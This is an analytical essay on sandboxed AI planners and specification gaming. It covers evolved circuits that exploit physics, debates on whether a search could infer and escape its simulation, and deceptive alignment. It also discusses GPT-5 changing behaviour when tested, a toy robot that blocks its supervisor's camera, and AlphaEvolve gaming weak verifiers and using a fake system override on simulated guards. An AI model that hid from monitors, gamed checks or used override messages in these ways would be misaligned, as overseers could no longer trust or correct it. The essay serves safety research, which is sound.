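In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It used 100 cells in the corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can change. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, far too fast to time the tones directly, and Thompson provided no clock. Every candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone, and its score was roughly the difference between its average output voltages for the two. Thompson ran a population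 of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

Even the measuring equipment affected the scores. It responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that copied its input to its output could get a small positive score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson had to weight the two averages differently, by less than 1%, to bring their score down to zero.

By about generation 4,100, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without spoiling its performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson thought such cells might act through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which is part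 of the chip's logic.

The circuit was less delicate than later accounts suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes it as working only at the laboratory's specific temperature and exploiting the manufacturing quirks of one chip. In Thompson's tests, it worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and made brief errors at 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

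That shows the circuit depended to some extent on the details of the silicon, though Thompson had not yet tried a second chip. In later experiments he planned to score every candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping the results would work on any chip of that type.

### Scoring the same circuits in a computer model

If Layzell had scored the circuits in a computer model, no radio would have evolved, because the model would not have contained the signals from the PCs. The search might still have produced a circuit that picked up radio waves once somebody built it, but this ability would not have raised the circuit's score. Dharna and colleagues likewise conclude that the radio could evolve only because evolution took place in a physical medium.

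Bird and Layzell argue more generally that a search inside a simulation can't develop a sense that the simulation's writers did not provide for, because they have to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the device. A device can develop a new sense only if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus. Their other example is an apparatus that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with extra current, and in about half a day the apparatus could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

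A planner on an ordinary computer is in the physical world too, but its parts have fixed roles and are built not to respond to most stimuli. Digital circuits push each voltage towards a clear 0 or 1, and a clock gives the signals time to settle, so small disturbances usually die out. Thompson deliberately left out these constraints, and the circuits that evolved used the transistors of a digital chip as analogue parts.

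The model's omissions still affect which circuits a search can find. When the researchers simulated a circuit that had depended on the oscilloscope, it worked once they represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. A search inside that simulation could have evolved the same dependence. But a simulation of the real oscillators failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance that the researchers expected. A search scored by this simulation would have rejected those oscillators along with the radios.

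### Fixed calculations and measured scores

These results suggest that designers should score plans with a fixed calculation that gives the same answer every time, rather than with a measured quantity. For example, the calculation could count computational steps, but it should not use elapsed time.

The rule matters more for systems with foresight. The radio circuits exploited their measurements through trial and error, but a planner with a model of the measuring equipment could plan to interfere with it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that generally intelligent reinforcement learners such as AIXI would seek arbitrary power in order to intervene in how their own reward is provided.

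The data-centre planner needs some measurements, because M starts from the current temperatures. If the planner takes one snapshot and uses it for every plan, no plan can influence the readings, although the readings influence which plan wins. If M read the sensors again during the search, a plan's score would depend on when the planner evaluated it. The planner might even be running on a server in the same building, in which case heat from its own calculations would reach the sensors and affect later scores. For similar reasons, it is better to stop the search after a fixed number of plans than after five minutes.

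Making the calculation repeatable is harder than it sounds. Byrnes gave the example of a race condition, a fault that lets physical timing affect the calculation because the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. A commenter on the same post noted that GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, aren't deterministic. One reason is that parallel processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the totals differ. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. This difference can change which of two plans with almost equal scores is chosen. Programmers can keep the order the same on every run, but this usually makes the calculation somewhat slower.

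*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* originally gave deterministic computation as an example of self-unawareness, but Byrnes later withdrew the example. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary learning agent can be deterministic. Determinism therefore doesn't rule out self-knowledge, but it is the right property for preventing the outside world from affecting the scores.

Redundancy can deal with most of the remaining errors. If three computers calculate each score and each independently makes a mistake once in a million calculations, two or more will be wrong about three times in a trillion. But the errors may not be independent. A plan that puts an unusual load on the processor might cause the same error on all three machines. A processor with a design fault may also get the same sum wrong every time, which amounts to a bug in M and gives the search an inside shortcut. Checking the winning plan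 on a different type of processor would probably catch most errors of both kinds.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a related requirement that, if AI systems redesign the hardware they run on, any changes must preserve numerical behaviour and the reproducibility of training. It treats such redesign as a longer-term target.

Some searches for new hardware already use calculated scores. *Joint Hardware-Workload Co-Optimization for In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) applies a genetic algorithm to chip designs, with a score that combines energy, delay and area. Nobody has built the candidate chips, so the delay is an estimate, not a measurement.

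Calculated scores can be badly wrong, though. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) looks for neural networks that suit unconventional hardware. It found that widely used quick formulas for estimating a network's quality correlated negatively with its accuracy once the hardware's imperfections were taken into account. A search that relied on them would have tended to pick worse networks. The paper's search instead trained every candidate in full, with noise. This is slower, but the training still counts as a fixed calculation if software generates the noise from a fixed seed.

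Designers can also reserve physical measurements for a shortlist of designs. Suppose one design in a million exploits something in the laboratory, and shortlisted designs are no more likely to do so than other designs. If engineers build ten from the shortlist and keep the one that measures best, the chance that they keep an exploiting design is at most about one in 100,000.

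## Can a strong enough search infer that there is an outside world?

The search that produced the evolved radios worked by trial and error and had no model of the laboratory. A more capable search might build such a model, hypothesise that its simulation runs on a computer in a larger world, and deliberately look for a leak. The second of the four premises, that M does not represent the outside shortcut, would not prevent this, because the planner would have its own representation of the outside world in addition to M.

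### Planning the search

Bostrom suggests that a tool might plan to acquire more computers and remove anyone who could interrupt it. His argument begins with ordinary good practice in computing. Searching well involves deciding which areas to explore first and by what methods, what data to gather, and how to divide the available computing power. Making these decisions is itself a planning problem, with its own criterion, such as a high enough chance of finding a satisfactory answer in the time allowed.

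Skalse accepted that a powerful tool would probably optimise its own computation in this way, but had not seen a good argument that this would lead it to act on the world, and could not think of one.

Let *b* be a way of conducting the search, S a model of how the search will go, and V the criterion. The program picks the *b* that maximises V(S(b)). In a chess program, S may be only a formula for how much a closer look at one line of play is likely to change the choice of move, and *b* can only be an order in which to look at lines. The program cannot choose to buy a computer, and S contains nobody who might interrupt the search. Bostrom's unorthodox plan can score highest only if S represents both the purchase and the people who might interrupt, either because programmers put them there or because the program worked them out.

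Programmers might have a sensible reason to include the planner in its own model. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best realistic plan within its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social power. The AI itself is one of those resources, and an unusually effective one, so the best plans will use it. The planner can find these plans without inferring anything, but only if its model lists it as an available resource and includes what it can do. The data-centre simulation has no such entry, though the model for a planner that advises a company on its budget might well have one.

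A plan that arises inside a search also needs something to carry it out. Cohen and Hutter make this point in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, against a related argument of Yudkowsky's. If part of a program works out keystrokes that would order more computers by email, no computers arrive, because that part only returns the list of keystrokes to the rest of the program, and nothing types them. If the available actions were instead writing values into certain memory cells of the same machine, returning the answer would also carry it out. But someone would have to explain why a planning routine inside a search would be working on that problem.

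The program might still infer the existence of an outside world by itself. In the comments on Skalse's post, one person pointed out that an optimisation algorithm inside a clever system doesn't necessarily have access to everything the system knows. Another replied that the algorithm might not need that access, because it could use its hardware as makeshift sensors and build its own model of the world.

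### Comparing models as well as plans

Running M in full for every candidate plan is often too slow, so a strong planner would look for simpler models that predict what M will do and search in those instead. It would then compare hypotheses about M as well as plans, and some critics of sandboxed planning think this is where the isolation fails. One hypothesis is that M is a program on a computer in a physical world. This is false of M as a piece of mathematics but true of the machine that runs M. If the planner tested the hypothesis by trying to exploit a leak, and there was a leak, the test would succeed.

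The critics consider a toy world, meaning whatever M describes, safe if and only if it takes fewer bits to describe than the physical world and the toy world together. This criterion is based on a numerical version of Occam's razor. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write as a program gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. A hypothesis also loses weight for whatever it fails to predict. If it needs another 50 bits to spell out the exceptions, its weight falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰.

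Suppose that describing the toy world alone takes 2,000 bits and describing the physical world plus the toy world takes 2,300. Before any evidence, the odds are 2³⁰⁰ to 1 against the larger hypothesis, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 1. Now suppose that ten scores in a billion come out wrong because a compressor next to the computer disturbs its memory whenever the compressor starts. The toy-only hypothesis has to list these errors. Identifying each wrong calculation takes about 30 bits and giving its result might take another 10, so the ten errors add 400 bits. If the larger hypothesis includes the compressor and predicts every error, it needs no extra bits. The totals are now 2,400 and 2,300 bits, so the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of a physical world.

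That comparison leaves out the hypotheses in between. If the compressor starts at regular intervals, the planner could keep the toy-world hypothesis and add a rule that every hundred-millionth score is wrong by a certain amount. That rule might take 60 bits.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Extra bits for the ten errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy world alone | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Physical world plus toy world | 2,300 | 0 | 2,300 |
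| Toy world plus a rule for the errors | 2,060 | 0 | 2,060 |

The odds favour the patched toy world over the physical world by 2²⁴⁰ to 1. If the compressor starts irregularly, no short rule can patch the toy world, but the physical-world hypothesis also has to predict when the compressor starts. That may depend on the weather and on who opened a door, and specifying those details takes bits too. The physical-world hypothesis would be more probable only if the same few facts about the physical world explained many different anomalies.

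An allowance of 300 bits for the physical world is also low. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes another 59. The laws of physics and a rule for reading a Go board off a pattern of voltages would take more bits.

Still, enough evidence can outweigh any finite penalty on the hypothesis that there is an outside world, and some evidence doesn't need a leak. A simulation contains arbitrary numbers, and a hypothesis about where they came from might allow a shorter description of them. Go has very few such numbers. The size of the board, 19, takes about nine bits to state, so a theory about the makers of Go could save at most nine bits there. The data-centre simulation might contain 2,000 pipe diameters at 16 bits each, which is 32,000 bits. If every pipe comes in one of twelve standard sizes, a program can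 list the sizes once and then state which one each pipe has, which takes about 7,400 bits. A search that found this pattern would have learned a fact about the outside world, since the sizes are standard only because manufacturers make them that way. So the more detail a simulation takes from the real world, the stronger the critics' argument looks.

But a regularity in pipe sizes has no bearing on how the computer works. To change the planner's choice, a hypothesis about the outside has to predict that some plan will score better than M alone would suggest. If the scores come from a fixed calculation and the hardware works, no such plan exists, and the hypothesis fails whenever the planner tests it. Inference could direct a search towards a leak only if the leak already exists.

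One defence is to fix the planner's model in advance, so that it never compares hypotheses about what M is. The critics reply that optimising directly over a fixed model is intractable for hard problems, and that searching through hypotheses is what makes a planner powerful. AlphaZero is at least a partial counterexample. Its rules are fixed, and it learns a function that takes a board position and returns numbers. Training selects from an enormous range of such functions, but they take only board positions as input and don't describe a computer or a building. It is unclear whether engineers can keep the hypotheses this narrow for messier tasks. They could let the planner use any approximate model to suggest plans, and then rescore the best ones with M itself on a different machine. A plan that scored well only because of a leak in the first machine would probably lose its advantage.

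### Model N and Model M

Cohen and Hutter argue that a planning process inside a computer would not normally arrive at the hypothesis that there is an outside world. Their paper is about imitation learners, systems that learn to predict what a human would do, and much of it replies to stories in which some part of the learner takes over the rest. One story, which they take from a 2008 text by Yudkowsky, closely resembles Bostrom's. In this story, good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and control over humanity and its resources would help with most goals, so the part that directs attention will try to gain control.

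Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent. They note that producing one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which taking over the world is less obviously useful. Their main reply concerns the subagent's model of what its own actions do. In Model N, the actions affect only the computation under way, and nothing that happens after it finishes counts. In Model M (no relation to the simulation M), the actions control a computer on Earth and can affect the rest of the planet through it. The argument has five premises:

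- An agent that pursues a goal needs beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
- If two models both fit the consequences of past actions, and one is much simpler, the agent is unlikely to take the more complex one seriously.
- Model N is much simpler than Model M.
- Until now, no action of the subagent has had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished.
- Model N therefore fits everything that the subagent's actions have done so far.

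If these hold, the subagent will not treat its actions as affecting the outside world, so it has no reason to look for a way out.

One objection to the third premise is that an imitation learner already has to know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth contains the computer on which the learner runs, so Model M should need no extra length. Cohen and Hutter answer that Earth contains only the actions the subagent takes, while choosing an action also requires evaluating the ones it will not take. Model M therefore needs a procedure for overwriting the state of one particular computer in the description of Earth and working out what would follow. The laws of physics don't specify this procedure, so it makes the model longer.

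The data-centre planner is safer than the imitation learner here because its simulation contains only pipes and air. Model M would have to add the rest of the planet as well as the procedure.

Cohen and Hutter base the fourth premise on how engineers build computers. Manufacturers work hard to make the hardware follow the program under normal use, so an accidental effect on the outside world is unlikely. A deliberate one is also unlikely, because the subagent has no reason to seek one until the first leak happens.

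### After a first leak

Once a leak has had a visible effect, the fourth premise is false, and the fifth no longer holds either. The second may still be true, but it no longer favours Model N, because it applies only when both models fit the past. The first and third are unaffected. Model N is still simpler, but it no longer fits everything observed. In terms of description length, the third premise is that Model M takes more bits to describe, and the fourth is that Model M has not yet offset any of those extra bits by encoding the evidence more briefly.

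The word "visible" matters in the fourth premise because every computer gives off heat and radio noise. These emissions don't violate the premise as long as nothing comes back to affect the computation. Random errors aren't enough to support Model M either, because the two models differ on what the subagent's actions do, and random errors don't depend on those actions. The evolved circuits violated the fourth premise from the first generation, since their scores came from measurements of the circuits themselves.

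Cohen and Hutter's appeal to normal use seems reasonable for a program that does ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about a first, accidental leak from a search that evaluates billions of strange plans. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, a fault called Rowhammer. A plan whose evaluation happened to read one row very often might change a score stored next to it, and a planner that kept the highest stored score could then return that plan. That would be a plan-dependent leak, but the simplest explanation of it would be that reading one row many times changes its neighbour. A hypothesis about electric charge in a chip would take more bits to state, and one about a building with people in it would take more still, so each would have to explain something further to justify its extra length.

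### A predictor that has read about computers

Byrnes proposed the self-unaware oracle as a system with no representation of itself, but later described how such a representation might arise. In *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, and in a comment under Skalse's post, Byrnes considered a system that learns by predicting hidden parts of a fixed set of data. The task makes it a solver, and its designers would presumably try hard to keep it from interacting with the world. But if it learned a great deal about the world from the data and could also inspect its own processing, it might eventually work out that it was an AI and form hypotheses about its surroundings. One might be that its operations affect its own data by some unintended route, such as radio signals. If it used certain plausible heuristics to make predictions, it could then start choosing predictions for their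 effects. Byrnes was not very confident about any of this.

The story challenges the third premise because it describes a case in which Model M might take few extra bits to specify. A system that has read about computers, AI and radio already has those concepts. It needs only to add that the thing making these predictions is one of the machines it has read about. Cohen and Hutter would reply that it still has to represent what each possible action would do to that machine. That seems right, but for such a system the extra length might be hundreds of bits instead of many thousands, and a modest amount of evidence could outweigh it.

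Byrnes's hypothesis would also be false in the case described. The data were on the disk before the system started, so unless it can overwrite them, no radio signal will make its predictions more accurate, and training doesn't reward it for trying to send one. The system might still act on the false hypothesis. Byrnes's story requires a system to have knowledge of the world and access to its own workings, and the data-centre planner has neither. If its designers replaced its simulation with a model trained on the whole internet, it would gain at least the knowledge of the world.

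### Optimisers that training produces

Many planners contain neural networks, so part of the search may follow methods that nobody wrote. A commenter on Skalse's post raised the possibility that training might turn a solver into a world optimiser, and thought it very likely that in many cases the solver would appear early in training and the world optimiser later. The commenter added that a solver with the wrong objective is enough to cause trouble, because it may stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong thing. In a Go program, for example, a network might rate positions by captured stones instead of estimating who will win. It would choose bad moves, but its objective would still concern the board.

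An optimiser with aims in the world is a different case. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described how one might survive training. It would behave well during training so that the training procedure left its goal unchanged, then pursue that goal once people used the system. They called this possibility deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter adapted the argument to imitation learners and raised two objections.

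Cohen and Hutter first object that the optimiser would need very specific beliefs: that it is part of a program on Earth, that its outputs during training change its own parameters, and that its outputs afterwards change the world. Training selects only for accurate predictions, and a model in which everything ends when the computation ends predicts just as well. They also deny that an optimiser could deduce from physics what it "is". An agent has to predict what its available actions lead to, but it doesn't have to identify itself with any part of the world. Existing planning programs don't, and Cohen and Hutter see no theoretical limit on how well such a planner can perform. If they are right, getting better at planning is not enough to make a planner locate itself in the world.

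The other objection is that training would gradually remove the optimiser. To behave well, the network must contain a part that predicts humans accurately. The optimiser's only useful contribution during training is to pass on that part's output, which is trivial. Training would therefore repurpose the optimiser's parameters, and an optimiser whose only real choice is whether to pass on the prediction could not prevent thousands of parameters from changing. This seems plausible if training goes on long enough, but the objection doesn't include an estimate of how long that is.

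Cohen and Hutter also point out that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learners that learn from real experience. They assert that the main example fails for agents trained on outcomes that a model generates, but leave out the reasons as beyond their paper's scope. AlphaZero learns entirely from simulated games, so this case matters most for sandboxed planners. One partial argument is that an optimiser can save bad behaviour for deployment only if it can tell deployment from training. A network that receives only Go positions gets the same kind of input in a training game as in a match on a real board. The opponent's style may differ, but nothing in the training would connect that difference with a world outside the game.

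### Intelligent beings inside a hypothesis

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that an extremely powerful predictor might come under the influence of beings that exist only in its hypotheses. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, the predictor considers many possible worlds as explanations of its data. Some of those worlds contain intelligent beings who guess that somebody might be simulating them to make predictions. The beings broadcast sequences of observations, and by luck one sequence matches the predictor's data exactly. The predictor then treats their world as a plausible explanation and predicts whatever they broadcast next, which might include a few well-timed errors that serve their interests in our world. Christiano thought it possible, but not likely, that the argument is correct for the AI systems people will end up building.

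If the predictor learned a simulation of the data centre from sensor readings, the errors would appear in M. Some plan would score higher than it should because the beings wanted someone to carry it out. A hand-written simulation would not have this problem, because writing one doesn't involve comparing possible worlds.

The dispute is again about description length. According to Christiano, the beings would broadcast observations from worlds that are important and open to manipulation. Let D be the probability distribution from which they choose these worlds. A program that explains the data through the beings has to specify their universe, their choice of D, which world they picked from D, and where in that world the observations come from. Cohen and Hutter propose a rival program that specifies D directly and then has the same last two steps. They think it is much simpler because it leaves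 out the beings. Christiano had suggested that specifying where the observations come from takes such a long description that there could be a better explanation. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings have to get this location right too, so it adds the same length to both programs.

They are surely right about the location, but their case about D is weaker. 

A universe with simple laws might take few bits to describe, and its inhabitants could work out which worlds are important and easy to manipulate, concepts that would be hard to define in a short program. But a program that simulates their universe also needs some extra bits to specify where in it to read the broadcast. That number might be small, because inhabitants who wanted a predictor to find them would choose a place that is easy to specify.

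Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation involving beings were the simpler one, people should also believe it about everything they have observed in their own lives. The argument also applies only to a predictor that can consider whole universes and what their inhabitants would do. A network that predicts temperatures in a building has far too little computing power for that.

### Recognising a synthetic environment

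Some AI researchers have suggested making an AI doubt whether it has ever left a simulation. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times, so that it might hesitate to seize control even in the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a smart AI would see through this.

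Some argue that an AI could tell reality from a simulation, for three reasons. First, reality is big and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, unlike the world of a game like Minecraft. Second, reality responds to intelligence in ways that are hard to fake. If a superhuman AI made a trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow within a day, and the operators of a simulation could not plausibly imitate them. Third, reality would be the first place the AI had encountered where the same simple laws governed both the world and the AI, unlike a video game with an AI attached.

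All three reasons concern an AI that is already in the real world and compares it with earlier simulations. A sandboxed planner can't make that comparison. A version of the first reason would work from inside a simulation, but only for a mind that knew it existed. If such a mind saw that nothing in its surroundings could have produced it, it would have good grounds to suspect that there was something else. A Go board can't produce a Go program, but the search in a Go program can't make this inference because it has no observation of itself to explain.

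Current language models do have that starting point. If Anyone Builds It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of test. GPT-5 learned from a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of AI systems and how people test them, so it did not have to infer an outside world from the details of a simulation.

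## Does narrowness prevent shortcuts inside the simulation?

A planner can take shortcuts in its simulation even if it has no representation of anything outside it, as it did with the pumps whose energy use rounded to zero. Indifference to effects that don't change its score keeps the data-centre planner from frightening its operators, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts, because those improve the score.

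### Bombers, carbon atoms and an empty list

In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and it scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulation sometimes recorded no force.

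*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 anecdotes, and many of them follow this pattern. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After they patched the model, the next result broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

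Sometimes the flaw came from a deliberate choice to save computing time. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's underside could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the robot upwards, and the added energy let the robot vibrate its way across the ground.

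In other cases the simulation is exact and the objective is at fault. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the score measured how far a program's output differed from correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and from then on every candidate received a perfect score. This is a software version of an inward leak, because evaluating one candidate changed the files that the scoring relied on. The data-centre planner is safer in this respect, since its plans are lists of settings that M reads, and they cannot delete anything.

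The organisers chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the selection isn't evidence of how often a search goes wrong. But the stories do show that finding a shortcut inside the simulation takes very little intelligence.

### A camera inside the model

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a case where the unwanted plan defeats a safety measure. A robot moves around a small grid that contains six blocks and a hole. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole, so it gets a reward of 1 at the end if it has done so, minus a tiny penalty for each step. Because the set-up is noisy, each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of earning the reward. The expected reward before penalties is therefore 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for all six. A simple supervisor watches the bottom row through a camera and turns the robot off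 once the camera shows a block in the hole.

If the robot's model contains only the grid and the blocks, the robot will plan to push all six blocks into the hole. But the supervisor turns it off after the first, so the designers still get what they wanted. If the model also contains the camera and the supervisor's rule, the robot can plan around them by pushing one block in front of the camera and then pushing the others into the hole. This earns less than 0.01 more reward than stopping at one block, and going from two blocks to six adds less than 0.0001. A maximiser will still pursue the extra reward if the extra steps reduce its reward by less than they add.

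Armstrong later programmed a simplified version and worked out what the robot would do at different planning depths, which roughly measure how far ahead it can predict. *Toy model of the AI control problem* reports that at depth 6 the robot pushes one box into the hole and the camera then turns the robot off. At greater depths it blocks the camera first, and pushes in two boxes at depth 17 and all of them at depth 20. Someone who tested the robot only at depth 6 would have concluded that the supervision worked.

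*AI Risk Demos* proposes a Monte Carlo tree search for the same problem, but the program that ran on that site was a DQN, which does not plan. A DQN is a neural network that learns by trial and error which moves earn rewards. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a 5 × 7 grid, a reward probability of 0.8 to speed up learning, and a separate reward for each block. Within 3,000 actions, the agent seemed to have learned to push a box into the hole, and by 30,000 it seemed to have learned to move a block into the bottom row first. People watching such a learner would have many chances to notice this, but a planner with an accurate model gives no such warning, because it can find the plan before carrying it out.

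Limiting the planner's outputs does not necessarily help. Armstrong describes a variant in which the planner only names a block, and a very simple robot pushes that block towards the hole. The planner names a block whose route passes in front of the camera, waits until that block is in the way, and then names another. One commenter suggested ending the run whenever anything obstructs the camera's view, which would rule out this plan, but only because somebody had thought of it beforehand.

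### The optimizer's curse

A simulation can mislead a planner even if it has no bugs and is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

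If *n* plans have equal true value and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the plan with the largest error gets the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the plan's true value by σ × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). This is about 0.85σ for three plans, 2.5σ for a hundred and 4.9σ for a million. If errors in the data-centre scores have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts, the top score among a million equally good plans will overstate the saving by about 49 kilowatts on average.

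m(n) grows slowly, never exceeding √(2 ln n), a bound that appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a pattern Smith and Winkler still found after correcting an error in their simulation (2007). If the plans' true values and the errors both have standard deviation σ, the best-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9σ above the average plan, and half of that difference is real. In this case, searching harder leads to more disappointment but also finds better plans.

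Bugs are worse. Suppose the scores are exact, except that a bug like Feldt's overflow gives one plan in a million a perfect score regardless of merit. The last column below shows the true quality of the plan the search returns, in standard deviations above the average plan.

| Plans examined | Normal errors, equally good plans: excess of the winner's score over its true value | One plan in a million gets a perfect score by mistake: average true quality of the winner |
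|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.4σ | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 4.9σ | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 5.3σ | 0.0 |

At first, searching through more plans improves the result. Then the search starts to find plans that trigger the bug, and by ten million plans it returns a plan no better than a random choice. Engineers who had run only the smaller searches would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to stop.

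Accepting only what passes a threshold can inflate measurements, just as picking the highest scorer can. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single change with a true effect of −*e*, measured with noise of standard deviation *e*. If an engineer accepts the change only when it looks like an improvement, about one such harmful change in six gets through, and the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53*e* on average.

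### Errors in learned models

If M is learned from data, its errors are likely to be largest where the data are sparse, and nothing stops the search from exploring those regions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work from 1995 on behaviour that does well in simulation but poorly in reality. It takes the current name for the problem, *model exploitation*, from papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019.

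In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers trained a planner inside a learned model, which they kept fixed, to move a cube with a robot arm. In some failed attempts, the arm missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. Better search can't fix an error in the model, so the researchers ran the trained planner, collected its failures, and retrained first the model and then the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper leaves open when the planner would start exploiting the model again.

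It can be hard to tell whether the model or the search caused a failure. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model and computing budget, and counts the rest of a planner's failure rate as search error. Nobody can measure that minimum directly, but if a second planner fails less often with the same model and budget, the first planner's search error is at least the difference between their failure rates.

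Testing a model's average accuracy is not enough to rule out exploitation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment effects that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data from random assignment. But there is little data on the treatment that the model rates best, and the model can predict an arbitrarily large benefit from it when the real benefit is zero.

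*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the world. When the set of possible policies is large enough, every imperfect model is exploitable, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the world does or the ranking is trivial, with every policy equally good. Exploitability in this sense may do little harm, because the two policies might both be terrible, in which case the planner would choose neither, or they might be almost equally good. The paper also proves that a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation if it doesn't look too many steps ahead.

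A more powerful optimiser does not always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample random variations with planners that follow the model's gradients, which might lead them to its errors more efficiently. When planning ten steps ahead, every planner's predicted reward was between 2.05 and 2.19 points higher than the reward it received. The paper found no evidence that a planner combining the two methods exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Some of the overestimate was present before any search began, because the researchers had fitted the model's estimates of future reward towards the high end.

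### Weak verifiers in mathematics

In mathematics, M can be exact, so a search might seem to have little to exploit. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write and revise programs that search for mathematical objects. Code called a verifier scores the results, and the best programs become the basis for the next generation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

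Georgiev and colleagues also observed AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes in the set-up, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". One of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, gave an example in the post *Math discovery at scale* (2025). They had asked for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The verifier accepted distances that agreed to a high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in virtually the same place. The published score penalises very short sides, and with it AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

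The search sometimes still found good solutions under stricter scoring. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A verifier that checked the sofa only at separate moments might miss it passing through the wall in between, so Tao and colleagues counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

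AlphaEvolve is not a narrow planner, because its language model has learned about far more than geometry. It didn't need that knowledge for the polygon trick, but it did for a later experiment with a logic puzzle. Cheap language models played three guards, some of whom might lie, and AlphaEvolve had to question them to find out which door hid $110. Within minutes it had a logically perfect strategy, but this earned only $83 on average because the convoluted questions confused the guards. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording and then explicitly proposed to attack the simulation. Its final strategy used a fake system override to order the guard to tell the truth, and won $110 every time. As with a Go program trained against a simulated human who can feel fear, the simulation contained something that words could manipulate, so manipulation raised the score.

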